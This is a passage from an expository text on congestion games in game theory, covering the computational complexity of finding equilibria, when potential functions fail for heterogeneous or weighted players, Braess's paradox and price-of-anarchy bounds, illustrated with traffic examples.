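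They found such a method for networks where all players share an origin and a destination and costs never fall with use. The method replaces each road with n parallel lanes that carry one player each, where the kth lane costs what the road costs at a load of k. It then finds the lowest total lane cost of sending n players through the new network, which is a standard problem with fast solutions. Since the cheapest lanes fill first, the total cost of the lanes used on a road is that road's part of Rosenthal's function R, so the solution minimises R and is a pure equilibrium. In the bridge example, the bridge becomes 100 lanes costing 10.5, 11, 11.5 and so on, and the long road becomes 100 lanes costing 40 each. The sixtieth bridge lane also costs 40, so filling 59 or 60 bridge lanes gives the same lowest total, and these are the two equilibria found earlier.

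A later paper, *Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, describes a wider class of games with fast algorithms, including games on networks where the players share only an origin.

Fabrikant and colleagues showed that finding a pure equilibrium is a hard local search problem for congestion games in general. In a local search problem, every candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate that no neighbour improves on. The class PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains the local search problems in which it is fast to produce a first candidate, to calculate a candidate's value, and to either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Finding a pure equilibrium belongs to PLS. The candidates are the states of the game, their value is R, and two states are neighbours if one player's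 switch leads from one to the other. Each step can be computed quickly, but the search may take a very large number of steps.

A problem is PLS-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. Fabrikant and colleagues showed that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete by turning a problem already known to be PLS-complete into a congestion game. Each player joins one of two teams and belongs to several groups of three. Each group has a weight w and two resources, one for each team. A player uses his team's resource in each of his groups. A resource costs nothing with one or two users and w with three, so R is the total weight of the groups whose members all join the same team. A pure equilibrium is a division into teams in which no single player can lower R by switching. No fast algorithm for finding such a division is known, and most researchers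 doubt that one exists.

The same holds when all players choose from the same strategies and these need not be routes through a network. It also holds when the strategies are routes through a network but players have different origins and destinations. Ackermann and colleagues extended the hardness results to linear costs, as Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) note in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*.

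Fabrikant and colleagues also found that some games have states from which every improvement path to equilibrium is exponentially long. Ackermann and colleagues then proved that in some networks with a common origin and destination, players who start from certain states and always switch to their best route need exponentially many steps to reach equilibrium, even though a computer can find one quickly with the lanes method.

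Much of the difficulty comes from players being indivisible. In the continuum model with costs that never fall with use, an equilibrium minimises a convex function, and fast methods can find one even when players have different origins and destinations.

### Settling for almost an equilibrium

People may not bother to switch for a tiny gain. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can cut his cost by more than a factor of α by switching alone. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding such an equilibrium is still PLS-complete in general, for any polynomial-time computable α.

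It does help under further conditions. Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues (2011), in *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*, describe a result by Chien and Sinclair for games where all players have the same strategies, costs are positive, and one more user never multiplies a resource's cost by more than a fixed factor. If players switch only when they save at least a given percentage, and the one with the largest saving goes first, they reach an approximate equilibrium after a polynomial number of switches. Magniez and colleagues found that the problem is PLS-complete again if some resources have negative costs, meaning that an authority pays people to use them, while others still have positive costs.

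Caragiannis and colleagues found a fast algorithm for games in which players have different sets of strategies to choose from. If each cost function is linear and has no negative coefficients, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut his cost by more than a factor slightly above 2. It sorts players into blocks by the cost each would face alone, and starts with the block where that cost is highest. Players in that block may switch only if this cuts their cost by a factor of slightly more than 2, while those in the next block may switch for almost any gain. When no such switches remain, the first block's choices become final, and the algorithm moves down one block. Costs differ so much between blocks that later switches hardly affect the earlier players. For costs that are polynomials of a higher degree, the guaranteed factor is much larger.

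The sequence of switches is short, but somebody has to direct it. A 2-approximate equilibrium is also a weak prediction, because in the bridge example every load from 19 to 100 is one. Even with all 100 drivers on the bridge, a driver who switched alone would only cut the trip from 60 minutes to 40, which is less than a factor of 2.

### Equilibria with random choices

A congestion game may have randomised equilibria as well as pure ones, so finding an equilibrium of either kind might be easier than finding a pure one. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that the problem is still hard, though probably less so. It is complete for the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD's hardest problems include finding a randomised equilibrium of an arbitrary finite game. Other researchers had just shown that this overlap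 equals the class CLS (continuous local search). Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of a function, and a typical problem in CLS is to find, with very high precision, a point where it comes to rest.

Their proof allowed strategies to be arbitrary sets of resources, so it left open whether the problem is also hard when strategies are routes through a network. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (September 2026) settled this question, which had been open since at least 2006, in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium, pure or randomised, is CLS-complete for network congestion games. Earlier work had shown that the problem belongs to CLS, and they showed that it is as hard as any problem in that class. This holds even if each road's cost is a constant times its load, every player adds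 equally to the load, and the roads are one-way and never lead back to where they started.

The proof starts from games in which each player has two actions and shares a payoff with each of his neighbours. The researchers first show that finding an equilibrium of these games is CLS-complete. They then build a road network in which each player has two sensible routes, one for each action. Any of these routes shares exactly one road with each of another player's two routes, and the delay on that road is smaller when the corresponding pair of actions has a higher payoff. The rest of the network makes every other route too slow to consider. This requires roads whose delay hardly depends on the players' choices. Because delays are proportional to load, the researchers create such roads by adding many players who have only one route each.

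The theorem applies to games where players have different origins and destinations. If everyone has the same origin and destination, the lanes method still finds a pure equilibrium quickly. The theorem also covers only exact equilibria and does not rule out a fast method for approximate ones. Like the results on PLS, it shows that a fast algorithm would let us solve every other problem in the class quickly too, but it does not prove that no fast algorithm exists.

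### What hardness means for predicting behaviour

If players in every congestion game quickly reached an equilibrium by a procedure that a computer could imitate, imitating them would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. If no such algorithm exists, then however cleverly players adjust, there must be games in which they do not reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time, so the existence of an equilibrium is not enough to predict that people will be in one.

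This reasoning applies to the hardest games, and a given road network or market may not be one of them. Exponentially long improvement paths require an enormous range of costs. If costs are whole numbers, every switch lowers R by at least 1, and R is at most the number of players times the number of resources times the highest cost. If 100 drivers use 50 roads, and each road takes a whole number of minutes up to 60, no improvement path can have more than 300,000 switches.

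People may not reach an equilibrium even when it is easy to compute. The equilibrium of the bridge example takes one line of algebra to find, but drivers who react too strongly to yesterday's traffic never settle there.

Players who are far from equilibrium may still do reasonably well as a group. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a result by Fanelli and others for games with linear costs, in which players take turns switching to their best strategy. If everyone gets a turn often enough, total cost comes within a constant factor of its minimum after a number of switches almost proportional to the number of players. This holds even in games where reaching an equilibrium would take exponentially long.

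## When does the potential argument fail?

The existence and convergence results for finite games depend on a potential function, which in turn assumes that all users of a resource bear the same cost, that they all add the same amount to its load, and that the cost depends only on that resource's load. Real traffic violates all three assumptions. Which results still hold depends on which assumption fails and on whether the players are discrete or infinitely small.

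### Players who feel congestion differently

The mildest difference between players is a personal fixed cost. Suppose one driver dislikes bridges and would accept five extra minutes to avoid one. His cost of crossing is the bridge time plus 5, and the 5 stays the same however many others cross. If we add every player's fixed costs for the resources he is using to Rosenthal's function R, then when one player switches, the sum changes by exactly as much as his own cost. The sum is therefore an exact potential. *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences* (Milchtaich, 2009) credits this result to two groups of researchers in 1997.

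The potential can disappear when congestion itself affects players differently. In his 1996 paper, Milchtaich lets each player choose one resource, whose cost to him rises with use at his own rate. In one of his examples, restated here in minutes, each of three drivers can in effect use two of three roads:

| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | – | 28 alone, 31 shared | 26 alone, 32 shared |
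| Driver 2 | 26 alone, 32 shared | – | 28 alone, 31 shared |
| Driver 3 | 28 alone, 31 shared | 26 alone, 32 shared | – |

Suppose driver 1 starts on road B and the other two on road A.

| Switch | Roads of drivers 1, 2 and 3 afterwards | Minutes for the driver who switches |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 moves to C | C, A, A | 28 → 26 |
| Driver 2 moves to C | C, C, A | 32 → 31 |
| Driver 3 moves to B | C, C, B | 28 → 26 |
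| Driver 1 moves to B | B, C, B | 32 → 31 |
| Driver 2 moves to A | B, A, B | 28 → 26 |
| Driver 3 moves to A | B, A, A | 32 → 31 |

In each of the six switches, a driver moves to his best road. The time each driver saves by switching adds up to nine minutes over the six switches, yet everyone ends where he began, so the game has no potential.

The game nevertheless has two pure equilibria. With the drivers on C, A and B respectively, each travels for 26 minutes, and with them on B, C and A, each travels for 28. Milchtaich proved that every game of this type has at least one pure equilibrium. He adds the players one at a time. Given an equilibrium among the players so far, a newcomer joins his best resource, which then has one extra user. If someone there would rather leave, he moves to his best alternative, which then has the extra user instead, and so on. Nobody moves twice, because a player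 who has moved chose his resource when it had the extra user and all the others had their lowest loads, so later moves can't make another resource better for him than his own. The moves therefore stop, and nobody wants to switch.

Milchtaich shows that players can also reach an equilibrium from any starting state, not only from an empty road. With n players and r resources, some sequence of at most r × n(n + 1)/2 best responses is enough. If the next player to switch is chosen at random, and each dissatisfied player always has at least some fixed positive probability of being chosen, the players reach equilibrium with probability one. The cycle above continues only if the drivers keep switching in that exact order. If driver 3 moves to road B right after the first switch, everyone has a 26-minute trip and the process ends.

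Cycles cannot occur when there are only two resources. Suppose drivers choosing between two roads did cycle, and take the moment when the second road is busiest. The driver who has just joined it prefers it to the first road even then. At every other point in the cycle, the second road is no busier and the first is no emptier, so he never switches back, as a cycle would require him to do. Drivers in the bridge example can therefore differ in how much they mind congestion and still reach an equilibrium.

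There may not even be a pure equilibrium when strategies combine several resources. Suppose two streets run west to east and two run north to south, crossing at four junctions. Driver 1 travels east along the north or the south street, and driver 2 travels south along the west or the east street, so they always share exactly one junction. Sharing a junction delays driver 1 only at the north-east and south-west junctions, and driver 2 only at the other two. Whichever driver is delayed can avoid the delay by changing streets, but the other driver is then delayed instead. This game is matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games* contrasts such games with network games where players differ only in origin and destination, which always have a potential.

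### People who value destinations differently

Differences in taste weaken the potential argument less if they concern where people are going. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (July 2026) models a continuum of players who each put their own value on every outcome, such as a destination, and may use several resources to reach it. In its main example, a mass of 9 travellers chooses between two destinations. Their values for the two are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 3. At load x, the trip to the first destination costs 33 + 6x and the trip to the second costs 4x.

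In equilibrium, a mass of 0.5 goes to the first destination at a cost of 36, and a mass of 8.5 goes to the second at a cost of 34. The costs can differ because those who choose the first destination value it at least 2 more than the second. If a group uses several routes to the same destination, those routes must still cost the same.

If a person's benefit is value minus cost, the equilibrium still maximises a single function, which is the total value of the destinations when people are assigned to them in the best way, minus Beckmann's function. In the example, sending slightly more traffic to the first destination raises Beckmann's function at a rate of 36 − 34 = 2. It raises total value at the same rate, because the next traveller in line prefers that destination by 2. For other forms of benefit, such as value divided by cost, this result does not apply, but an equilibrium still exists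 if benefits and costs are continuous.

Hard capacity limits can remove the equilibrium, as the lane closure on the bridge did under the basic definition. If the bridge can carry at most 50 cars, everyone on the long road would still rather cross when it is full, but they cannot.

### Lorries and cars

Rosenthal's proof treats any player as the last to arrive, which is valid only if the order of arrival does not affect the sum R. The order usually does affect R when players differ in size. Suppose a lorry adds as much to the load as three cars. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, multiply each player's cost by the player's size. This doesn't affect the player's choices, but it means the lorry's cost counts three times in the sum. The table shows the sum of the costs on arrival for one car and one lorry on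 an empty road. In the last row, the lorry's cost has a weight of 7 and the car's a weight of 4.

| Cost at load x | Car arrives first | Lorry arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + x/2 | 10.5 + 3 × 12 = 46.5 | 3 × 11.5 + 12 = 46.5 |
| x² | 1 + 3 × 16 = 49 | 3 × 9 + 16 = 43 |
| 2ˣ | 4 × 2 + 7 × 16 = 120 | 7 × 8 + 4 × 16 = 120 |

The order in which the car and the lorry join makes no difference on the bridge, so the potential still exists there. With a cost of x², the two orders give totals that differ by 6, which is also the result of the four-switch test, where the car and the lorry take turns joining and leaving the road. Weighting the two costs differently doesn't fix this. For the orders to agree on an empty road, the lorry's cost would need 15/7 times the weight of the car's, but with another car already there it would need 7/3 times. A cost of 2ˣ avoids this problem because an extra car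 doubles every term in both totals, so the same weights work with or without it.

Harks and colleagues proved that these are the only cases. A set of continuous cost functions guarantees a weighted potential, whatever the players' sizes and strategies, if and only if one of the following holds:

- every function in the set is affine, meaning that it has the form ax + b
- every function has the form a × exp(φx) + b, with the same φ throughout.

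Only affine cost functions guarantee an exact potential. Affine and exponential costs cannot be mixed, because affine costs require weights of 3 to 1 for the lorry and the car, while 2ˣ requires 7 to 4. Exponentials with different values of φ cannot be mixed either, because they also require different weights.

A game without a potential can still have a pure equilibrium, but one isn't always guaranteed. *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012) shows that for games with three or more players, the same two families are the only sets of continuous cost functions that guarantee a pure equilibrium. For two players, the guarantee requires that the functions all be monotonic and that any two that aren't constant be the same up to a scale factor and an added constant.

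The potential argument can fail in the example with four junctions. Suppose a car travels east and a van, which counts as two cars, travels south. The north-west and south-east junctions take x² minutes to cross at load x, and the other two take 4.5x minutes.

| Shared junction | Minutes for the car | Minutes for the van |
|---|---|---|
| North-west or south-east | 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| North-east or south-west | 13.5 + 1 = 14.5 | 13.5 + 4 = 17.5 |

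The car prefers to meet the van at a north-west or south-east junction, while the van prefers the other two. Either can change the kind of junction where they meet by switching streets, so one of them always wants to move, although both face the same rising cost functions.

The condition excludes functions that engineers use. Harks and Klimm mention the fourth-power formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads and a standard formula for queues in telecommunications, 1/(u − x), where u is capacity. For each formula, some game with three players and identical cost functions has no pure equilibrium. Other games with these functions may still have one, but deciding whether a given weighted game does is NP-hard, so no fast general test is known.

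Where restricting the cost functions is unrealistic, restricting the strategies can help guarantee an equilibrium. If each player uses one resource, and its cost is the same for all its users and never falls with load, every improvement path ends, whatever the players' sizes. A player who switches can raise costs only for the users of the resource he joins, and their new cost is the same as his, which is lower than his old one. If we list everyone's costs from highest to lowest, the first entry that changes is therefore lower than before. Harks and Klimm report that Ackermann and others extended the existence result to strategies with the matroid structure described in the previous section, and showed that for any other structure there are rising costs that leave a weighted game without a pure equilibrium.

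A pure equilibrium is harder to guarantee when players have both unequal sizes and personal cost functions than when they have only one of these. Milchtaich's 1996 paper gives an example in which three players of sizes 1, 2 and 3 each choose one of three resources. In effect, the players are arranged in a circle, each has a left and a right option, and each does best by choosing the opposite of the player before. Three players cannot all do this at once, so there is no pure equilibrium. Milchtaich applies the result to animals choosing where to feed. With more than two feeding places, an equilibrium may not exist if individuals differ both in what they like and in how fast they eat. In 2009 Milchtaich showed that personal fixed costs can be enough to prevent a pure equilibrium, with an example of eight players of different sizes and five resources. If the congestion cost is linear, a weighted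 potential exists, and so does a pure equilibrium.

### Approximate potentials

A function that only roughly follows the players' costs can still show that an approximate equilibrium exists. Giannakopoulos and Poças (2022) state the general condition in *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games*. Suppose each resource has a function that rises, when a player joins, by between a and b times the product of his size and his cost there. Then, in the state where the sum of these functions is lowest, no player can cut his cost by more than a factor of b/a.

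Beckmann's integral is one such function. On a road that costs x², a lorry that joins one car raises the load from 1 to 4 and the integral by 21. The lorry's cost times its size is 16 × 3 = 48, so the ratio is about 0.44. For polynomial costs of degree d without negative coefficients, the ratio lies between 1/(d + 1) and 1, so the state that minimises the sum of the integrals is a (d + 1)-approximate equilibrium. Caragiannis and Fanelli first reduced the factor to d with a function designed for polynomials. Giannakopoulos and Poças get the same factor by adding to the integral a term that depends on the sizes of the individual players.

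Giannakopoulos and Poças obtain a factor of 3/2 for concave costs, which rise ever more slowly. *Approximate pure nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* had already given that figure, along with 4/3 for quadratic costs, but they report that its proof for the concave case was incomplete. In *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018) constructed a smooth version of Rosenthal's function that guarantees a factor rising from a constant towards d + 1 as the ratio of the largest player size to the smallest grows.

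Some error is unavoidable, because in some two-player games with polynomial costs, every state lets a player cut their cost by a factor of more than 1.153. The general guarantees are much weaker, with a factor of 4 for the fourth-power road formula. Individual games can come much closer to equilibrium than these guarantees. When the car and the van meet at the north-west junction, only the van would save time by switching, and it would save half a minute out of 18.

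### Unequal players in a continuum

Differences in vehicle size cause fewer problems when every vehicle is very small. One more lorry still slows each car three times as much as one more car slows each lorry, so externality symmetry fails and there is no exact potential. But multiplying every lorry driver's cost by three makes the two effects equal without changing anyone's choices. Beckmann's function, with loads counted in cars, is then a weighted potential for any continuous cost function, not just affine and exponential ones, because no vehicle is large enough to change the load it meets.

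Dupont and colleagues point out in their October 2026 paper that this remedy requires a single measure of size. Suppose that the delay at one charging station depends on the number of cars, that the delay at another depends on the energy they draw, and that some cars need three times as much energy as others. Symmetry requires equal weights at the first station and weights of 3 to 1 at the second. In general no weights satisfy both conditions, so minimising a potential no longer finds the equilibrium.

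The existence proof adds a random personal shock to each driver's cost at each station. The shocks are distributed so that, among otherwise identical drivers, the share who choose station i is proportional to exp(−Cᵢ/σ), where Cᵢ is the cost without the shock and σ is the strength of the noise. These shares determine congestion, which affects the costs and therefore the shares. For every positive σ, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some allocation is consistent with the costs it produces. As σ shrinks to zero, such allocations lead to a pure equilibrium of the original game, provided that exact ties between stations affect a negligible share of drivers.

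The equilibrium is also unique if each station's delay depends on a finite number of such measures and never falls when one of them rises. The proof compares two supposed equilibria, much like Milchtaich's uniqueness proof for players who each choose one resource. Nobody would leave the station whose delay fell the most from the first equilibrium to the second, so its delay could not have fallen. Neither result shows that drivers who adjust step by step would reach the equilibrium.

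### Roads that delay each other

At a junction where a side road meets a main road with priority, traffic on the main road delays the side road but not the other way round. Suppose 100 people live along each road, and each can drive or take a train that needs 40 minutes. With x cars on the main road and y on the side road, the driving times are

main road: 10 + x/2

side road: 10 + y/2 + x/4.

The main road settles at 60 cars. The side road then takes 25 + y/2 minutes when y cars use it and settles at 30 cars, and every trip takes 40 minutes.

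This game has an equilibrium but no potential. The slopes of a potential would have to equal the two driving times minus the 40 minutes by train, so integrating these differences between two states would have to give the same total along every path. The train contributes the same amount on every path, so we can compare the driving times alone. Putting 60 cars on the main road and then 30 on the side road gives integrals of 1,500 and 975, or 2,475 in total. Filling the side road first gives 525 and 1,500, or 2,025, so a potential would need two different values at the same state. The gap of 450 is 60 × 30 × ¼, the product of the two loads and the difference between the cross-effects. Weighting the groups cannot remove the gap, because one of the cross-effects is zero. The example needs two separate groups because a single population with only two strategies always has a potential.

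Michael Smith in 1979 and Stella Dafermos in 1980 described such equilibria with a variational inequality instead of a minimum. Let fᵢ be the traffic on strategy i and Cᵢ(f) its cost. A division of traffic f is an equilibrium if, for every other possible division g,

the sum of Cᵢ(f) × (gᵢ − fᵢ) over all strategies i is at least zero.

At equilibrium, no reassignment of the travellers lowers the total cost, with each strategy's cost held at its current value, because everyone already uses their cheapest strategy. If some people were using a strategy that cost more than another available to them, moving them would lower the total. At 60 and 30 cars, every option takes 40 minutes, so the total time is 8,000 minutes however we reassign the 200 people. At 80 and 30 cars, the main road takes 50 minutes, and each driver moved from there to the train lowers the total by 10 minutes.

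When a potential exists, this inequality is the first-order condition for minimising it, as Dupont and colleagues note for their model. The inequality also makes sense without a potential, and it has a solution if the costs are continuous. The proof uses a rule that shifts the traffic a little away from higher-cost strategies and then moves it to the nearest possible division. This rule is continuous, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a division that it leaves unchanged, and that division is an equilibrium.

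The equilibrium is unique if, for any two different divisions f and g, the sum of (Cᵢ(f) − Cᵢ(g)) × (fᵢ − gᵢ) is positive. If f and g were both equilibria, adding their two inequalities would make this sum zero or negative. In the example, if f and g differ by p cars on the main road and q on the side road, the sum is p²/2 + q²/2 + pq/4, which is positive unless p and q are both zero. The condition holds because each road's Cᵢ depends more on its own traffic than on the other road's.

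With whole players, cross-effects can also remove the equilibrium. Suppose driver 1 chooses road A or B and driver 2 chooses C or D. Traffic on A blocks C, traffic on C blocks B, traffic on B blocks D, and traffic on D blocks A. In every state, one driver is blocked and can get through by switching roads, but the switch blocks the other driver.

### What survives each change

In the table, costs are continuous and never fall as a road's own load rises.

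| Change to the basic model | What fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fixed costs, equal sizes | Nothing | Exact potential, so every improvement path ends |
| Personal congestion costs, one resource each, finite players | Potential; paths can cycle with three or more resources | Pure equilibrium, reached if the order of switches is random |
| Personal congestion costs, several resources each, finite players | Guarantee of a pure equilibrium | Randomised equilibrium |
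| Different values for destinations, continuum | Equal costs across destinations | Equilibrium; an optimisation problem if benefit is value minus cost |
| Different sizes, finite players | Potential and guarantee of a pure equilibrium, except for affine costs or exponentials with one φ | Approximate equilibria for polynomial and concave costs; pure equilibrium with one resource each |
| Different sizes, continuum | Exact potential | Weighted potential if there is one measure of size |
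| Unequal cross-effects, continuum | Potential | Equilibrium as a variational inequality; unique if own effects dominate |
| Unequal cross-effects, finite players | Potential and guarantee of a pure equilibrium | Randomised equilibrium |

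## How much is lost when everyone chooses what is cheapest for himself?

In the bridge example, the 100 drivers travel for a total of 4,000 minutes at equilibrium, 450 more than necessary. With a continuum of players and affine costs (ax + b), the equilibrium total is at most a third above the lowest possible total in any network. The loss can be much larger if costs rise more steeply or if each player adds noticeably to the load.

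### What one more driver costs the others

When n drivers cross the bridge, they spend a total of n × (10 + n/2) = 10n + n²/2 minutes on it. This total rises with n at a rate of 10 + n, which is the marginal social cost of crossing. A driver choosing a route considers only his own 10 + n/2 minutes. The remaining n/2 minutes are the delay he causes the other drivers on the bridge, half a minute each.

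At the equilibrium load of 60, crossing takes a driver 40 minutes but adds 70 minutes to the total. If he took the long road instead, his own trip would still take 40 minutes and the others would save 30 between them. Each further driver who leaves the bridge reduces the total by slightly less, until the marginal social cost has fallen to the 40 minutes of the long road:

10 + n = 40, so n = 30.

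Thirty drivers then cross in 25 minutes and the other 70 travel for 40, for a total of 3,550 minutes. But this split doesn't last, because anyone on the long road can save almost 15 minutes by crossing instead.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) states the general rule, which goes back to Beckmann and colleagues. If each road's total cost is a convex function of its load, a division of traffic has the lowest total cost exactly when it would be an equilibrium among drivers who bore the marginal social cost of every road they used. The efficiency tolls in the next section use this rule.

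### Braess's paradox

In the bridge example, the drivers on the long road gain nothing from the better division of traffic. In other networks, every driver would gain from a different division, and closing a road can be enough to produce it. Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. The numbers usually used to illustrate it come from a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2012), *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*.

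Each morning, 4,000 drivers travel from A to B through either C or D. The narrow roads, A–C and D–B, each take x/100 minutes when x cars use that road. The wide roads, A–D and C–B, each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now suppose engineers build a link from C to D that takes no time to cross. While traffic is still evenly split, a driver who uses both narrow roads and the link needs only 40 minutes. Other drivers keep switching to this route, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road takes 45. Eventually all the drivers use both narrow roads, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A single driver who went back to his old route would need 85.

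Total travel time is lowest if 500 drivers take the link, which cuts the average trip slightly, from 65 minutes to about 64.7. The harm comes from the other 3,500 drivers taking it too.

Milchtaich (2001) shows in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* that, in a network with a single origin and destination, Braess's paradox can occur for some choice of cost functions exactly when the network is not series-parallel. A network is series-parallel if it can be built from single roads by repeatedly joining parts side by side or end to end. Every network that is not series-parallel contains the one in Braess's example, two routes with a link between them.

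Even on a series-parallel network, everyone may be worse off than necessary. In Milchtaich (2002), *Social Optimality and Cooperation in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, drivers choose between a quick road and a slow one, and then face the same choice again. A quick road takes 1 + 4x minutes and a slow one 6 + x, where x is the share of the traffic using that road. A quick road never takes more than 5 minutes and a slow one takes at least 6, so everyone uses both quick roads and travels for 10 minutes. If half took the quick road first and the slow one second, and the other half did the reverse, everyone would need only 9.5 minutes. Braess's paradox is impossible on this network, so slowing or closing roads cannot help everyone, and the drivers would have to coordinate.

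Milchtaich shows that a network rules out shared losses of this kind for every choice of cost functions only if each of its routes contains a road that no other route uses. Networks with this property are the extension-parallel networks described earlier. The bridge and the long road form one, so no division of the 100 drivers makes all of them better off. Their total travel time is still higher than it could be, so the shape of a network alone cannot guarantee the lowest total cost.

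### The price of anarchy

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring such losses by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost. Papadimitriou named this ratio the price of anarchy. In the bridge example it is 4,000/3,550, or about 1.13.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this ratio is at most 4/3 for a continuum of players with affine costs. Correa, Schulz and Stier Moses (2003), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, found a much shorter proof. Let xₑ be the load on road e in equilibrium and yₑ its load in any other division of the same traffic. Let C(x) and C(y) be the corresponding total costs.

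1. Hold the cost of each road at its equilibrium level. By the variational inequality from the previous section, no other division is cheaper at these costs, so C(x) ≤ the sum of (aₑxₑ + bₑ) × yₑ over all roads.
2. A square is never negative, so (yₑ − xₑ/2)² ≥ 0, which means that xₑyₑ ≤ yₑ² + xₑ²/4. The sum in step 1 is therefore at most C(y) plus a quarter of the sum of aₑxₑ².
3. The sum of aₑxₑ² is at most C(x), so C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4. This rearranges to C(x) ≤ 4/3 × C(y).

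In the bridge example, a quarter of aₑxₑ² is 0.5 × 60²/4 = 450 for the bridge and zero for the long road, and the total of 450 is exactly the time lost. Step 3 replaces the 450 with a quarter of 4,000, or 1,000. This is far too much because the 4,000 includes the fixed 10 minutes on the bridge and the fixed 40 on the long road, which are not caused by congestion.

The ratio reaches 4/3 when all the time drivers spend at equilibrium is due to congestion. Suppose traffic of total mass 1 chooses between a road that always takes time 1 and a road that takes time x at load x. Everyone uses the second road because it is never slower, so the total time is 1. An even split would reduce it to ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. This is essentially Pigou's example from 1920. Similarly, if a bridge takes 0.4n minutes when n drivers use it and the long road always takes 40, all 100 drivers cross the bridge in 40 minutes,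 although sending half of them by the long road would cut the total from 4,000 minutes to 3,000.

The bound also limits Braess's paradox. After a new road opens, drivers could still use the same routes as before, so the lowest possible total travel time is no higher than the old equilibrium total. With affine costs and one origin and destination, a new road can therefore lengthen trips by at most a third. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version of the paradox, it lengthens them by that much, from 3/2 to 2. They apply the same bound to a weight that hangs from a network of strings and springs. Just as closing a road can shorten trips, cutting a taut string can make the weight rise, but by no more than a quarter of its distance from the support.

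### Steeper costs

If the second road costs xᵖ instead of x, everyone still takes it at a cost of 1. But with a large p, moving a few drivers to the first road makes the trip much faster for the rest, so the lowest possible total cost is smaller.

| Power p | Share of traffic on the second road at the lowest total | Cost of that road at this load | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1/2 | 1.33 |
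| 2 | 58% | 1/3 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 1/4 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 67% | 1/5 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 1/11 | 3.51 |

If a road's cost is proportional to the fourth power of its traffic, the power used in the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, removing a third of the traffic cuts that cost by 80%. As the power p grows, the ratio of the total cost at equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost rises without limit, roughly in proportion to p divided by its logarithm.

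Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that these are the worst cases for any network whose costs are polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients. A large network with many origins and destinations is no worse than two parallel roads, because the short proof compares the loads one road at a time and never uses the shape of the network. For higher powers, the quarter in step 2 becomes the largest value of y(1 − yᵖ), and the rest of the proof stays the same. For p = 4 that value is about 0.535, which gives a bound of 1/(1 − 0.535) ≈ 2.15.

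Roughgarden also calculated the ratio for the queueing formula 1/(u − x). If R is the total traffic and u is the smallest capacity in the network, the ratio is at most

½ × (1 + √(u/(u − R))).

This gives 1.5 if the traffic amounts to 75% of the smallest capacity, and 5.5 if it amounts to 99%.

### A comparison with twice the traffic

Even where the ratio has no limit, Roughgarden and Tardos found a guarantee that holds whenever costs are continuous and never fall with use. The total cost in equilibrium is at most the lowest possible total cost of carrying twice as much traffic on the same network. In the bridge example, 200 drivers would need at least 7,550 minutes in total, well above the 4,000 that 100 drivers spend in equilibrium.

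We again fix each road's cost at its equilibrium level, cₑ(xₑ). At these costs no route has a lower cost than the ones drivers already use, so twice the traffic has a total cost of at least 2C(x), however it divides among the routes. Let yₑ be the load on each road with twice the traffic. If yₑ ≥ xₑ, the road's actual cost is at least the fixed cost, so cₑ(xₑ)yₑ ≤ cₑ(yₑ)yₑ. If yₑ < xₑ, then cₑ(xₑ)yₑ ≤ cₑ(xₑ)xₑ. In both cases, cₑ(xₑ)yₑ ≤ cₑ(yₑ)yₑ + cₑ(xₑ)xₑ. Summing over all roads gives 2C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x), so C(x) ≤ C(y).

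For queues, this result implies that doubling every capacity and letting users choose their own routes works at least as well as directing everyone optimally on the old network. Doubling a capacity from u to 2u changes the delay at load x from 1/(u − x) to 1/(2u − x), which is half the old delay at load x/2. The new equilibrium therefore has the same total delay as the old network would have in equilibrium with half the traffic. By the theorem, that is no more than the lowest total delay possible on the old network with all the traffic.

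### A finite number of players

The losses can be larger when each player adds noticeably to the load. In 2005 George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved that, with affine costs, the total cost in a pure equilibrium can be up to 5/2 times the lowest possible total.

To see why it cannot be more, suppose that each player considers switching alone to the strategy he would use in the best state, y. In equilibrium, this would not lower his cost. Now add up these comparisons for all players. On each resource, yₑ players would pay at most the cost at a load of xₑ + 1, so

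C(x) ≤ the sum of yₑ × (aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ) over all resources.

For any nonnegative integers x and y, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The sum is therefore at most (5/3)C(y) + (1/3)C(x), which gives C(x) ≤ (5/2)C(y).

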